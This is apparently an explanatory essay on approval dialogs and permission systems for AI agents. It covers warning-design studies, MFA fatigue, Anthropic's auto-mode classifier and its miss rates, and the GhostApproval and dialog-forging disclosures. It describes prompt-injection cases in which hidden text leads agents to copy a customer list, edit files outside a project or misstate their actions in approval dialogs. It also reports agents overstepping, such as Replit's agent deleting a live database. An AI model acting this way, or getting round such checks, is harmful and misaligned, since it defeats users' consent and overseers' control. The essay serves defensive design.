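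Being busy probably makes people more likely to approve requests without checking them. Wu and colleagues found that developers who had more trouble monitoring agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to approve code they didn't fully understand. The link was weak and concerned approving code rather than actions, but limited attention would affect both. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page can't know when an agent will read them, but can be fairly confident that the user will be in the middle of a task, because that is when agents ask for approval.

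Some users have no permission prompts to check. According to Anthropic's August post, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the prompts already turned off.

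## What makes a person stop and check?

Designers have tried many ways to make people look again at a dialog they usually click through. Most of the experiments tested security warnings and were done before AI agents existed. Their results are still useful because a person supervising an agent also sees many harmless requests before one that matters.

### Warnings that change their appearance

In the longest test, a three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, the rejection rate for risky phone apps fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same warning. For 47 of the 102 students, the warning kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated, and the rate fell only from 87% to 76%.

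Changing the design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline. These students still accepted nearly a quarter of the risky apps, even though they knew which permissions to refuse. They only had to read the warning, whereas someone supervising an agent also has to work out whether a request is dangerous.

Varying the design of warnings could also make fake ones easier to pass off as real, because people would have no familiar look to compare them with. The experiment didn't include fake warnings, so this is only a guess.

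### Delays, swiping and retyping

A dialog can also block the risky button until the person has waited or done something with the key fact. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several versions, all of which let people refuse immediately.

In the first experiment, 2,277 people thought they were reviewing online games. One game seemed to need a Microsoft plugin, and a dialog that looked like part of Windows named the plugin's publisher. Some people saw Microsoft's real name and others saw "Miicr0s0ft". A good dialog would discourage people from installing the plugin when the publisher was fake, but not when it was real.

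Another experiment, which 872 people finished, tested the effect of repetition by having people answer the same dialog over and over for a few minutes. One line in the dialog counted the dialogs, until it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The researchers counted how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

| Design | Installed from the fake publisher | Installed from the real publisher | Noticed the changed line at once |
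|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 61% | 63% | 14% |
| Key fact in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 15% |
| Animated highlight and five-second delay | 31% | 60% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the key fact | 36% | 56% | 58% |
| Retype the key fact | 32% | 60% | 73% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake plugin almost as often as the real one. Bright colours helped the first time people saw the dialog but did almost nothing after repetition. People saw the plain and coloured dialogs more often because they could dismiss them faster, but even with equal repetition, only 13% noticed the change in the plain dialog and 19% in the coloured one.

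Retyping worked best after repetition, but drawing attention to a fact doesn't help much if the person doesn't see why it matters. Of the 31 people who retyped the publisher's name and still installed the fake plugin, 23 could later pick the misspelled name from a list, so they had apparently read it. In pilot tests, people who read the name and installed the plugin anyway often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

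Longer delays don't seem to help either. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission to store a cookie or, in the suspicious version, to read every file on the computer. When the delay rose from five to ten seconds, approval of the dangerous request fell from 27% to 19%, but approval of the harmless one also fell, from 36% to 24%. Some people may have given up waiting. The groups had fewer than 40 people each, so these figures are rough.

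The next year, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied how often people saw the dialog before it changed. With a plain dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the delaying designs also became somewhat less effective, but swiping and retyping did not. The researchers preferred swiping because people got faster at it. In the 2013 experiment, the median time for a swipe fell from 37 seconds to under five.

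These repetition tests lasted minutes and had nothing to do with security. A developer who had to swipe 100 times a day for a year might learn to do it without reading, and neither paper's results rule that out.

#### Does having something to lose help?

The people in those tests lost nothing by clicking through. Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the test of swiping and then added money, with 1,236 participants. People earned a small bonus for each harmless dialog they clicked through and lost everything they had earned if they ignored an instruction to stop. (Everyone received the maximum afterwards.)

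People followed the dialogs' instructions more often when they risked losing money, and a larger bonus had a larger effect. A first loss also made people somewhat more careful, at least briefly, which fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps.

Employers could create a different kind of consequence by having someone review how people answer warnings. Busse and colleagues describe a small laboratory study in which email warnings told people that others could read their answers. Combined with tailoring the warnings to the situation, this remained effective when the warnings were repeated. They consider it impractical in many settings because somebody has to review the answers, but a company could perhaps do it for a few risky actions, such as payments to new accounts.

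### Default buttons and plain wording

There is much less evidence on buttons. Vance and colleagues cite a 2007 laboratory study in which, in risky situations, people ignored a warning less often when its buttons appeared in random positions. Moving the buttons stops people from clicking the same spot by reflex, but it doesn't make refusal the default.

None of these experiments tested a safe default by itself. It would help someone who presses Enter without reading, since the agent would then do nothing, but not someone who has already decided to click "Allow". It has little downside, though, so it seems worth having even without good evidence.

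The wording of a warning matters too. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge University, describes a study of malware warnings in which people ignored vague statements that a page might harm their computer but paid more attention to a specific warning that the page would try to steal their bank and card details. Social cues didn't seem to help, though naming the browser maker's security team had some effect on people who trusted that company.

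### What happened with login prompts

Many companies ask employees to confirm a login on their phones after entering a password. These prompts are probably the closest real-world test of approval dialogs under attack, because criminals have worked hard to get people to press "Approve".

*Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how an attacker who already has someone's password can send hundreds of approval prompts to their phone in a short time. The person may approve one by accident, to stop the interruptions, or because they assume one of the prompts is real. Tech.co names Uber, Microsoft and Cisco among the companies affected.

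*Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* (Weinert, 2022) reports that, in Microsoft's studies, about 1% of users accepted a simple approval request on the first try. An attacker with 500 users' stolen passwords could therefore expect about five approvals from sending each user a single prompt.

Microsoft responded with number matching, in which the login screen shows a two-digit number that the user has to type into the phone app. Someone who hasn't tried to log in doesn't have the number, so a tired or confused person can't approve the attacker's login just by pressing a button. Sending more prompts doesn't help the attacker, because each has a new number.

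Weinert writes that number matching, combined with showing the login's location and the app involved, "eliminated" these attacks in studies with real customers. He gives no figures, and Microsoft was promoting the feature. The claim is still plausible because people who didn't start the login won't know the number unless someone tells them, so the protection doesn't depend on them paying more attention.

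Asking people to compare numbers works much less well. In *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025) had 65 people each complete 24 logins. Participants saw a code on the login screen and a code on the phone, and were supposed to approve the login only if the two matched. They approved more than 95% of genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. The length of the code, four or six characters, made no significant difference.

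In the main attack the study considers, the attacker logs in just after the real user, who then approves the wrong prompt. If the user had to type the code from their own screen, the code wouldn't match the attacker's login, and that login would fail even if the user noticed nothing. Kiljan and colleagues saw the same advantage in making bank customers type the payment details.

### When the person believes the story

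Number matching fails when the attacker can talk to the victim. Okta's *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees and pretend to be from the company's IT support. When the employee enters a password on a fake page, the caller uses it on the real site and then tells the employee which number to enter. The caller can change the fake page during the conversation to match what they're saying.

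The employee in this case may be paying close attention. They type the right number because they think the call is genuine. An agent's user would probably retype the name of a malicious "driver" just as carefully if they believed the task needed it.

Okta recommends login methods such as passkeys, which are tied to the real website and don't work on a fake one. Okta sells such a product, but CISA gives similar advice and calls number matching an interim measure. Attackers are already trying to get around passkeys. Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes a campaign that probably tricks people into approving the registration of the attacker's own passkey.

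According to Okta, some banks and cryptocurrency exchanges are trying out a feature that lets customers open the company's app during a call to check whether they're really talking to an authorised representative. This can expose a false story because the app's answer doesn't depend on anything the caller says. Okta doesn't report any results.

CISA also advises companies to investigate refused login prompts, since a prompt the employee didn't trigger suggests somebody else has their password. A refused request from an agent could be a similar clue. If the dialog had a "Refuse and report" button, one careful employee could alert the company to an attack that others were approving.

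Number matching doesn't transfer directly to agents. It distinguishes a login that the user started from one that a stranger started, because the user can't see the number on a stranger's screen. But a hostile request from an agent appears in the user's own session, so the user would see the number and could enter it. An agent would have to ask for something that only the user knows, such as whom they intended to pay.

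### Tests of dialogs for agents

Few researchers have tested agents' approval dialogs on people. In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues wrote that no study had examined how developers decide whether to approve individual permission requests from coding agents.

In November, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reported an experiment with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but the attached file contained the full invoice rows.

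Each volunteer used one of four dialogs. The plain one briefly described the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

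| Dialog | Approved harmful requests | Approved harmless requests | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Organising them better may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, harmful approvals fell by an estimated 7.9 percentage points between the last two dialogs, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point fall to a 3.8-point rise.

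The summary didn't seem to help in the most complicated cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 harmful requests in these cases with each dialog. The researchers think a single sentence may compress such a chain too much.

The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, half of which were harmful. At work, they would see far fewer harmful requests and give most of their attention to something else. The study therefore shows that people can use the extra facts, but not that they would keep reading them at work.

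More information can also have side effects. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and eight while supervising an agent. According to the November paper, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and took more mental effort. The same paper cites a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find an agent's errors faster but also gave them false confidence.

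### Rewriting a vague request

Suppose Priya asks her agent to share some design drafts with Marek, an outside contractor. Hidden text in one of the drafts leads the agent to copy the company's customer list into the same folder. The agent then displays this request:

"Allow the agent to update sharing settings for Project files?"

This is true, but it leaves out nearly everything Priya needs to know. A better dialog could contain the following:

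| Part | What Priya sees | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Her request | "Share the design drafts with Marek." | Her own message, word for word |
| What will happen | Marek Nowak, from outside the company, will be able to open and copy all 14 files in "Project files". | The sharing request itself |
| What is unusual | The folder contains a customer list with 2,300 names. The agent copied it there today at 10:42. | The record of the agent's actions |
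| Can she undo it? | She can stop sharing later, but she can't take back copies that Marek has made. | A fixed rule for sharing files |
| A quick check | A link that opens the folder | The company's file system |
| Buttons | "Don't share" (the default), "Share without the customer list", "Share all 14 files" | The options available for this action |

The first two lines let Priya compare what she wanted with what will happen. The third gives the fact that makes the request dangerous. This line should appear only when the software finds something unusual, because people would soon stop reading it if it were always there.

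The fourth line shows her how serious a mistake would be. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for people working with agents, already uses this distinction to decide when to ask the person. A language model judges whether an action is irreversible or potentially harmful, and it is instructed to ask when unsure.

Checking takes one click, which matters because people tend to skip checks that take effort. The link has to open the real folder, not the agent's description of it. The middle button lets Priya finish her task safely. If her only choices were to share everything or stop working, she would have more reason to approve.

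For an action this serious, Priya could also have to type "customer list" when she chooses "Share all 14 files". Retyping held up best in the repetition test, and she would immediately see why these words mattered. For a payment, she could type the recipient and amount from her own records.

This example is easier than many real requests, because Priya knows what a customer list is. Commands are harder to explain. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* points out that a short command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. If the software can't work out what the script does, the dialog should say so, and the quick check might be to ask a colleague who can read the script.

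### What the better dialog costs

People may not read the longer dialog. It has about 70 words, not counting the buttons, and someone who sees it for every small action will probably start looking only at the buttons. Software could show the longer dialog only for actions that are unusual or hard to undo.

The dialog also leaves out the agent's explanation, because a compromised agent could use it to persuade Priya. This happened to one of the simulated users that Kodathala and colleagues tested. She might miss a useful reason, such as "Marek needs these files by noon", but she can still ask the agent for it after she has read the rest of the dialog.

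The software may miss the unusual fact. The system behind the November study missed 7 of 120 violations in a separate test and couldn't classify another 6. If Priya had learned to rely on the line about unusual facts, she might approve faster when it was missing. The researchers suggest testing whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries, but they haven't yet done so.

The time a check takes is a more certain drawback. Confirming a login on a phone takes nearly eight seconds on average, according to *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine. People there described the wait as short to moderate, and 4.35% of logins failed because the person didn't complete the step. A wait that short is tolerable a few times a day. In the November study, the best dialog took about 17 seconds longer than the plain one, which would add about 28 minutes a day for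 someone with 100 daily requests.

Many people would rather turn the dialogs off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes users who accept the risk of automatic approval rather than answer hundreds of prompts per session. If the November study's rates held at work and nobody turned off the plain dialog, the best dialog would stop more harmful actions than the plain one only if fewer than about 41% of its users turned it off.

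## When should the system ask the person less often?

The best dialog in the November experiment took people a median of 33 seconds to answer. At that rate, 100 requests a day would take someone 55 minutes. Five requests would take less than three minutes, and she would have time to open a folder or phone a supplier before answering. But software would then decide the other 95, and nobody would check those decisions as they happened.

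### What products use and what researchers study

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers and 26 security plugins alongside the 21 agent systems. They sorted the ways a person can influence an agent's security into five groups:

| Control | Products that use it (of 21) | Papers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Approval while the agent is running | 15 | 5 |
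| Rules written in advance | 14 | 13 |
| Labels for trusted and untrusted material | 0 | 8 |
| Automatic comparison of actions with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

They argue that researchers concentrate on the last two groups, which no product uses. Their own counts only partly support this. Rules written in advance are the most studied control, and most products have them. Only five papers study comparing actions with the user's request, the same number as for approval.

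Research and products differ more clearly in the kind of rule they use. Researchers often design formal languages for writing rules, with a separate program to enforce them. This is reliable, but most users couldn't write such rules. Several products let users write rules in ordinary language and rely on the agent's own model to follow them, so a prompt injection that takes over the model can also override the rules.

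Wang and colleagues suspect that trust labels aren't widely used because people find it natural to ask whether an action is risky, but not to classify every source of data. Automatic comparison requires no input from users, so when it blocks something they wanted, they may not know why.

They also think companies have learned from experience that people are more reliable judges than models. That's hard to infer from a list of features, since companies might use approval dialogs because they're easy to build. In March 2026, Anthropic launched auto mode, in which a model decides whether most risky actions may go ahead. The review covers products as of April, so its claim that no product left this decision to a model was already doubtful.

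### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a technical limit on what an agent's actions can reach, and it holds no matter what anyone approves. For example, the operating system might let the agent change files in one folder but block its access to the internet and the rest of the disk. The agent can then work inside the sandbox without asking the person, and has to ask only when it needs something outside. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

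A sandbox still works when an attacker has deceived both the model and the person, but only if its boundary is in the right place. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to live data during development.

Boundaries also tend to widen, because each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent can do a little more. The reviewers found only two products with any support for narrowing the limits again. Anthropic says that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability, and that tasks requiring the internet break the isolation. A sandbox also can't protect the files inside it, or stop an employee from changing a vendor's bank details by hand.

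Software can also try a command in a sandbox before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that does this and gives a model a short report of what changed. In one case, a user asked for a database update, and the trial run showed that the command would also delete three tables. The system blocked the command, and the agent made a backup and ran only the update. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report.

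A trial run is a promising way to handle commands that nobody can interpret by reading them. It works less well for actions whose effects lie outside the computer, because it can't show what a stranger will do with an email.

### Rules set in advance

With a rule, a user can decide on a whole category of actions at once. They might always let the agent edit files, never let it delete anything, and have it ask before spending money. The user still has to decide on each action under an "ask" rule.

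Yan simulated a supervised day of emails and travel with 113 people in three groups. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight of the 18 actions through and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. The third group wrote four rules before starting, covering spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

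| | Decided every action | Model decided some | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions that went ahead | 40.3% | 46.1% | 60.4% |

The rules cut the number of requests but gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule.

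The 66.8% may exaggerate how permissive these people were, because anyone who wrote a "never" rule for a category wasn't counted in it. The bottom row doesn't have this problem, since it includes the actions the rules blocked. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who decided every action. The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan also recruited some people only for the rules group, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

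It isn't clear why the rule writers approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous actions, much as some HAT-Lab participants took a warning to mean that the system was protecting them.

Rules can also be too broad. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without their approval. Many of these rules would have allowed almost any command. A person may write such a rule to get through one busy afternoon and then forget about it.

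Even a sensible rule depends on software recognising which actions it covers. Yan built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

### Models that judge each action

Anthropic introduced auto mode after finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), in a revision dated 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. However, sessions that a program starts still begin with manual approval. In October, Anthropic also announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

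Anthropic's March post explains how the check works:

1. Some actions that Anthropic considers safe, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check.
2. Riskier actions, such as running a command, go to a classifier. Its fast first stage blocks anything doubtful.
3. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged and makes the final decision.
4. If the answer is no, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
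5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the person has to take over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. A compromised agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something. But the classifier may lack a fact it needs, such as whether the agent found a job's name in a list or invented it.

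A separate check looks for injected instructions in what the agent reads and warns the agent about them. According to the August post, the classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do this anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff (March) | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
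| 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped (March) | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (March) | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers (August) | Missed 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company (August) | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

Auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous commands, while the paid testers missed 86.4% of the same commands. The 17% is about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

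The 0.4% rate of mistaken blocks also adds up over a long session. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that at one customer about 10% of sessions included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is doing real work. But if each session had 25 harmless actions, mistaken blocks alone would affect about 9.5% of sessions. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence unless someone checks what the classifier blocked.

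Anthropic also had an outside company test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. The test is also weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode.

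#### What independent tests found

Auto mode did much worse in tests where the user's request was ambiguous. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (plausible range 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers describe this as a stress test and warn against comparing it directly with Anthropic's 17%, which came from ordinary work.

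In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with newer versions of three products. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's authority (54%), Qwen Code's approved 28 of 35 (80%), and the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 78 of 84 (93%). The fall from 81% to 54% doesn't show that auto mode improved, because the two studies used different models and counted actions differently.

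The checkers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions. Statistically, none of the three clearly distinguished authorised actions from unauthorised ones. A stronger model didn't reliably help.

Much of the difficulty came from what the requests left out. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The test's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so even a perfect checker could only have guessed the rule.

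When the researchers added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of those actions, Qwen Code's 20% and Codex's 20% to 26%. Mistaken blocks fell to 2% or 3%. The agents also behaved better, proposing no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs with the rules stated. The added rules came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. The study also didn't include an attacker trying to mislead the checkers.

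### Systems that learn a person's preferences

Software can use a person's past approvals to predict their next answer, instead of asking them for rules. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected valid responses from 203 people, who imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with various tools. For each item, they could say yes or no, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time.

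The researchers then built a system that predicts a person's decisions from their earlier answers and those of people who made similar choices. It was correct 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it acted only on high-confidence predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the person would still have to answer the rest.

About 69% of the decisions in the data were approvals, so a system that always approved would have been right 69% of the time. Without any history for a person, the predictor was 66.9% accurate, slightly worse than always approving. With the person's answers to between one and four earlier tasks, its accuracy rose to 77.7%. The researchers tested it only on permanent answers and left out cases in which people wanted to decide again next time, which are probably harder to predict.

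With full coverage, the system approved 15.2% of the requests that people would have refused. It was least accurate on some payment, identity and employment details. For payment details, its mistakes were mostly refusals, which are annoying but safe.

Most participants (82.8%) let the assistant share data automatically at least once. That share fell to 74.4% when the assistant also asked for data it didn't need, so some people noticed and became more cautious.

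Nearly all the participants shared some data that the task didn't need, and a system that learns from their choices will do the same. If it learned from someone with approval fatigue, it would learn to approve nearly everything.

### Sorting ten actions

These methods work best together, with each handling the actions it suits. To choose between them, a designer can ask whether the person can undo the action, whom it affects, and whether outside material could have influenced it. Suppose Priya's agent wants to do the following:

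| Action | Can she undo it? | Whom or what does it affect? | Outside influence? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling in her draft | Yes | Her own file | No | Run |
| Summarize a supplier's brochure | Nothing to undo | What she reads | Yes | Run |
| Rename 200 photos using a guide from a website | Yes, if the software saves the old names | One folder | Yes | Run in a sandbox |
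| Email minutes she wrote to six colleagues she named | No | Colleagues | No | Run |
| Pay the usual supplier 20 units, as she asked | Not easily | Her company and the supplier | No | Run, under a rule that fixes the account and a maximum |
| Permanently delete last year's project files | No | Her whole team | No | Ask her |
| Send a price list to someone who emailed to request it | No | An outsider | Yes | Ask her |
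| Pay a supplier's new account, given in an email | Not easily | Her company and whoever owns the account | Yes | Ask her, after a phone call to the supplier |
| Install a program that a downloaded skill requires | Not reliably | Her computer, perhaps the company network | Yes | Block, and refer it to the IT department |
| Send saved passwords to an address found in a document | No | Everyone who relies on those accounts | Yes | Block |

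The system runs half of the actions, sends three to Priya for approval and blocks two. It can't decide from any one of the three questions alone. Priya can't take back the minutes once they're sent, but she chose both the text and the recipients, so asking her again would add little. The price list would also go out by email, but a stranger suggested sending it.

The system doesn't ask Priya about the last two actions because her approval would be poor evidence that they're safe. She can't inspect the program, and people rarely have a good reason to send anyone saved passwords. If she really needs either action done, someone who knows more can handle it outside the agent.

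Changing an action can also remove the need to ask. If the agent moves the project files to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, Priya can undo a mistake, so the agent can go ahead without asking. The agent could save the email with the price list as a draft for her to send when she next reads her mail. She would still decide whether to send it, but the agent wouldn't interrupt her.

The column on outside influence is the hardest for software to fill in. An agent that reads a hostile email may act on it two hours later, during an unrelated task, so the software would need a record of everything the agent had read. An agent that reads email all day would soon have a "yes" in every row. Starting a fresh session for each task would help. The table also treats each action separately, so it could miss a harmful combination like the copied and shared customer list.

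### Do fewer requests get better attention?

People may pay more attention to requests if they see fewer of them, since most heed their browsers' rare malware warnings but stop noticing messages they see often. In Yan's study, however, two of the groups had about 40% fewer requests than the first, and neither refused more of the unrequested actions. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so fatigue may not have had time to affect the results. Nobody seems to have tested a cut from 100 requests a day to five over several weeks, which is closer to what the new products do.

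The argument against asking less often is that nobody checks the actions that run silently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent attempts 100 hostile actions. The software blocks 70, asks the person about 15 and lets 15 run. If she refuses ten of the 15 she sees, 20 hostile actions succeed. Even if she refused all 15, the 15 that run silently would succeed. Someone who reviewed all 100 by hand would do better if she caught 90, but she would catch about 14 if she performed at the rate of Anthropic's paid testers.

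For most people, the software is therefore probably the better first check. A designer could reduce the silent failures by having the software prompt the person whenever it is uncertain, but as Weng found, this soon produces too many prompts on ordinary work. A company can also have somebody review a sample of the actions that ran. The review would come too late to stop a password theft, but it would show how often the software is wrong.

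A person who rarely has to decide may also lose the skill of judging requests. Someone who sees them every day learns what her agent normally does and may notice when something is out of place. If she sees only one a month, she has little to compare it with, and after weeks of good results she may assume it is fine. None of these studies lasted long enough to measure this effect. The loss may be small, since people who approve 97% of prompts without learning which ones were dangerous don't get much practice either. Occasional test requests, with the right answer shown afterwards, would give better practice, but each would be another interruption.

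### Asking at the start instead

People may use their attention better before the agent begins, since Claude Code's users seem to think harder about its plans than about its permission prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest software should look for ambiguities in a task and ask about them at this stage, when the user is already thinking about what they want. For example, if Priya tells an agent to clear out old files, it could first ask whether it may delete her colleagues' files.

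Results improved when Yang and colleagues stated the missing rules, which suggests that one such answer could prevent many bad decisions later. The answer would help both the agent and the model that checks it. Answering a specific question might also suit people better than writing general rules, because Priya probably knows which files she wants to delete today, even if she can't say what an agent should always be allowed to delete. Yang and colleagues didn't test how often an agent would need to ask, or whether people would give complete answers.

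## Who is responsible when a deceived person has clicked approve?

No combination of software checks and questions to the user will stop every hostile action, and a person will have approved some of those that get through. The agent's vendor can then argue that the user agreed to the action, and the user can reply that they agreed to something else.

Vendors and researchers argued publicly about this question in July 2026. *GhostApproval*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reported that a hostile project could get any of six coding assistants to change a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, while the approval dialog named a harmless file, came too late or never appeared. Wiz belongs to Google, which makes one of the six assistants, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions.

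### How the vendors responded

| Vendor | Product | Response by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Antigravity | Fixed on 22 May |
| AWS | Amazon Q Developer | Fixed on 27 May |
| Cursor | Cursor | Fixed by 5 June |
| Augment | Augment | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Cognition | Windsurf | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
| Anthropic | Claude Code | Rejected the report, and later said a warning already existed |

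Anthropic replied to Wiz in February that the attack was outside its threat model, meaning the set of attacks it designs the product to withstand. It pointed out that the user had confirmed they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. On 7 July it added that it had shipped a warning for such cases on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report.

The dates are hard to reconcile. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected, but Anthropic's release notes date that version to 13 February, after the warning is supposed to have shipped. The warning isn't in the notes for 5 February, though release notes often leave things out. According to the notes for 19 February, some permission prompts now gave a reason "instead of a bare prompt with no context". Perhaps the warning existed but didn't appear, or wasn't clear, in the case Wiz tested. Wiz confirms that recent versions warn the user.

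In 2025, Microsoft refused to classify a related report from the security company Checkmarx as a vulnerability. Checkmarx's *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* describes how planted text could change how Copilot Chat displayed an approval request. Microsoft replied that the attack needed several unusual user actions, didn't work reliably and came with warnings. It also said that it assumes users review and trust the code they choose to run. Checkmarx acknowledges that the display changed only after the user had answered, so it couldn't have affected their decision in that test. Microsoft might respond differently to a dialog that misleads people before they answer.

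### Did the user accept the risk?

Anthropic's reply amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. The user said that they trusted the project.
2. The user approved the action.
3. Someone who does both accepts responsibility for the result.

The first premise is true of Claude Code, which asks about trust at the start. But the user trusted a folder, and the change happened outside it. According to Anthropic's current documentation, when users approve actions manually, Claude Code can write only inside the folder where it started and needs explicit permission to change files in the folders above it. Trusting the project doesn't give that permission.

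The second premise fails for the tools that acted before asking. With the other tools, the user approved a change to one file and the agent changed another, which consent integrity is supposed to rule out.

The third premise is reasonable when the person could have seen the danger. Anthropic's documentation makes users responsible for reviewing commands and code before they approve them. If the dialog had shown the name of the sensitive file and the user had clicked without reading, it would be fair to hold them responsible. But a user who reads every word of a misleading dialog has done the review and still doesn't know what will happen.

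A better argument for the vendors is that they can't make a hostile project safe. A developer who runs the project's tests is running the attacker's code, and a more accurate dialog about file edits won't help. Vendors have to draw a line somewhere, and the trust question is a clear place to draw it. Anthropic does take that line seriously. In February it fixed what it called a "security issue" that let some commands run before the user had accepted the trust question. But although vendors can't prevent every harm, it doesn't follow that users have accepted the harms a vendor could easily have told them about.

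### Was it informed consent?

Wiz presents the counter-argument that consent requires accurate information. Spelled out, it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Approval counts as consent only if the person has accurate information about the facts that matter.
2. The dialog hid or misstated such a fact.
3. So the user didn't consent to what the agent did.
4. So the vendor is responsible.

The first premise needs a limit, because no dialog can reveal everything. Weng's prototype couldn't interpret most of the commands it encountered. If any missing fact cancelled the user's consent, vendors would be responsible for nearly every successful attack. A more workable rule would cover only facts the software had or could easily have found. GhostApproval would fall under this rule, since Wiz reports that several of the agents had identified the real target in their reasoning. Finding a file's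 real location before asking the user is also a routine check.

The second premise seems well supported for the tested versions, apart from the unresolved question about when Claude Code's warning began to work.

If the user didn't consent, the vendor can't use their approval as a defence, but someone still has to show that the vendor should pay. The attacker is the most obviously responsible, but is usually the hardest to find. The employer may have chosen an unsuitable tool, and the website that hosted the project may have ignored complaints about it.

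Wiz also says that most vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, but its own table shows that only three of the six had fixed it. A vendor can fix a problem without accepting blame for it, so the count is weak evidence about responsibility.

The informed-consent argument is the stronger one for GhostApproval, because the software could find the important fact and the user couldn't see it. That argument would be much weaker for the false payment task in the vendor email if the employee had an agent make the payment and the agent's dialog was accurate. The agent's vendor could then make a good case that the dialog worked as it should, although the assistant that wrote the misleading summary would be harder to defend.

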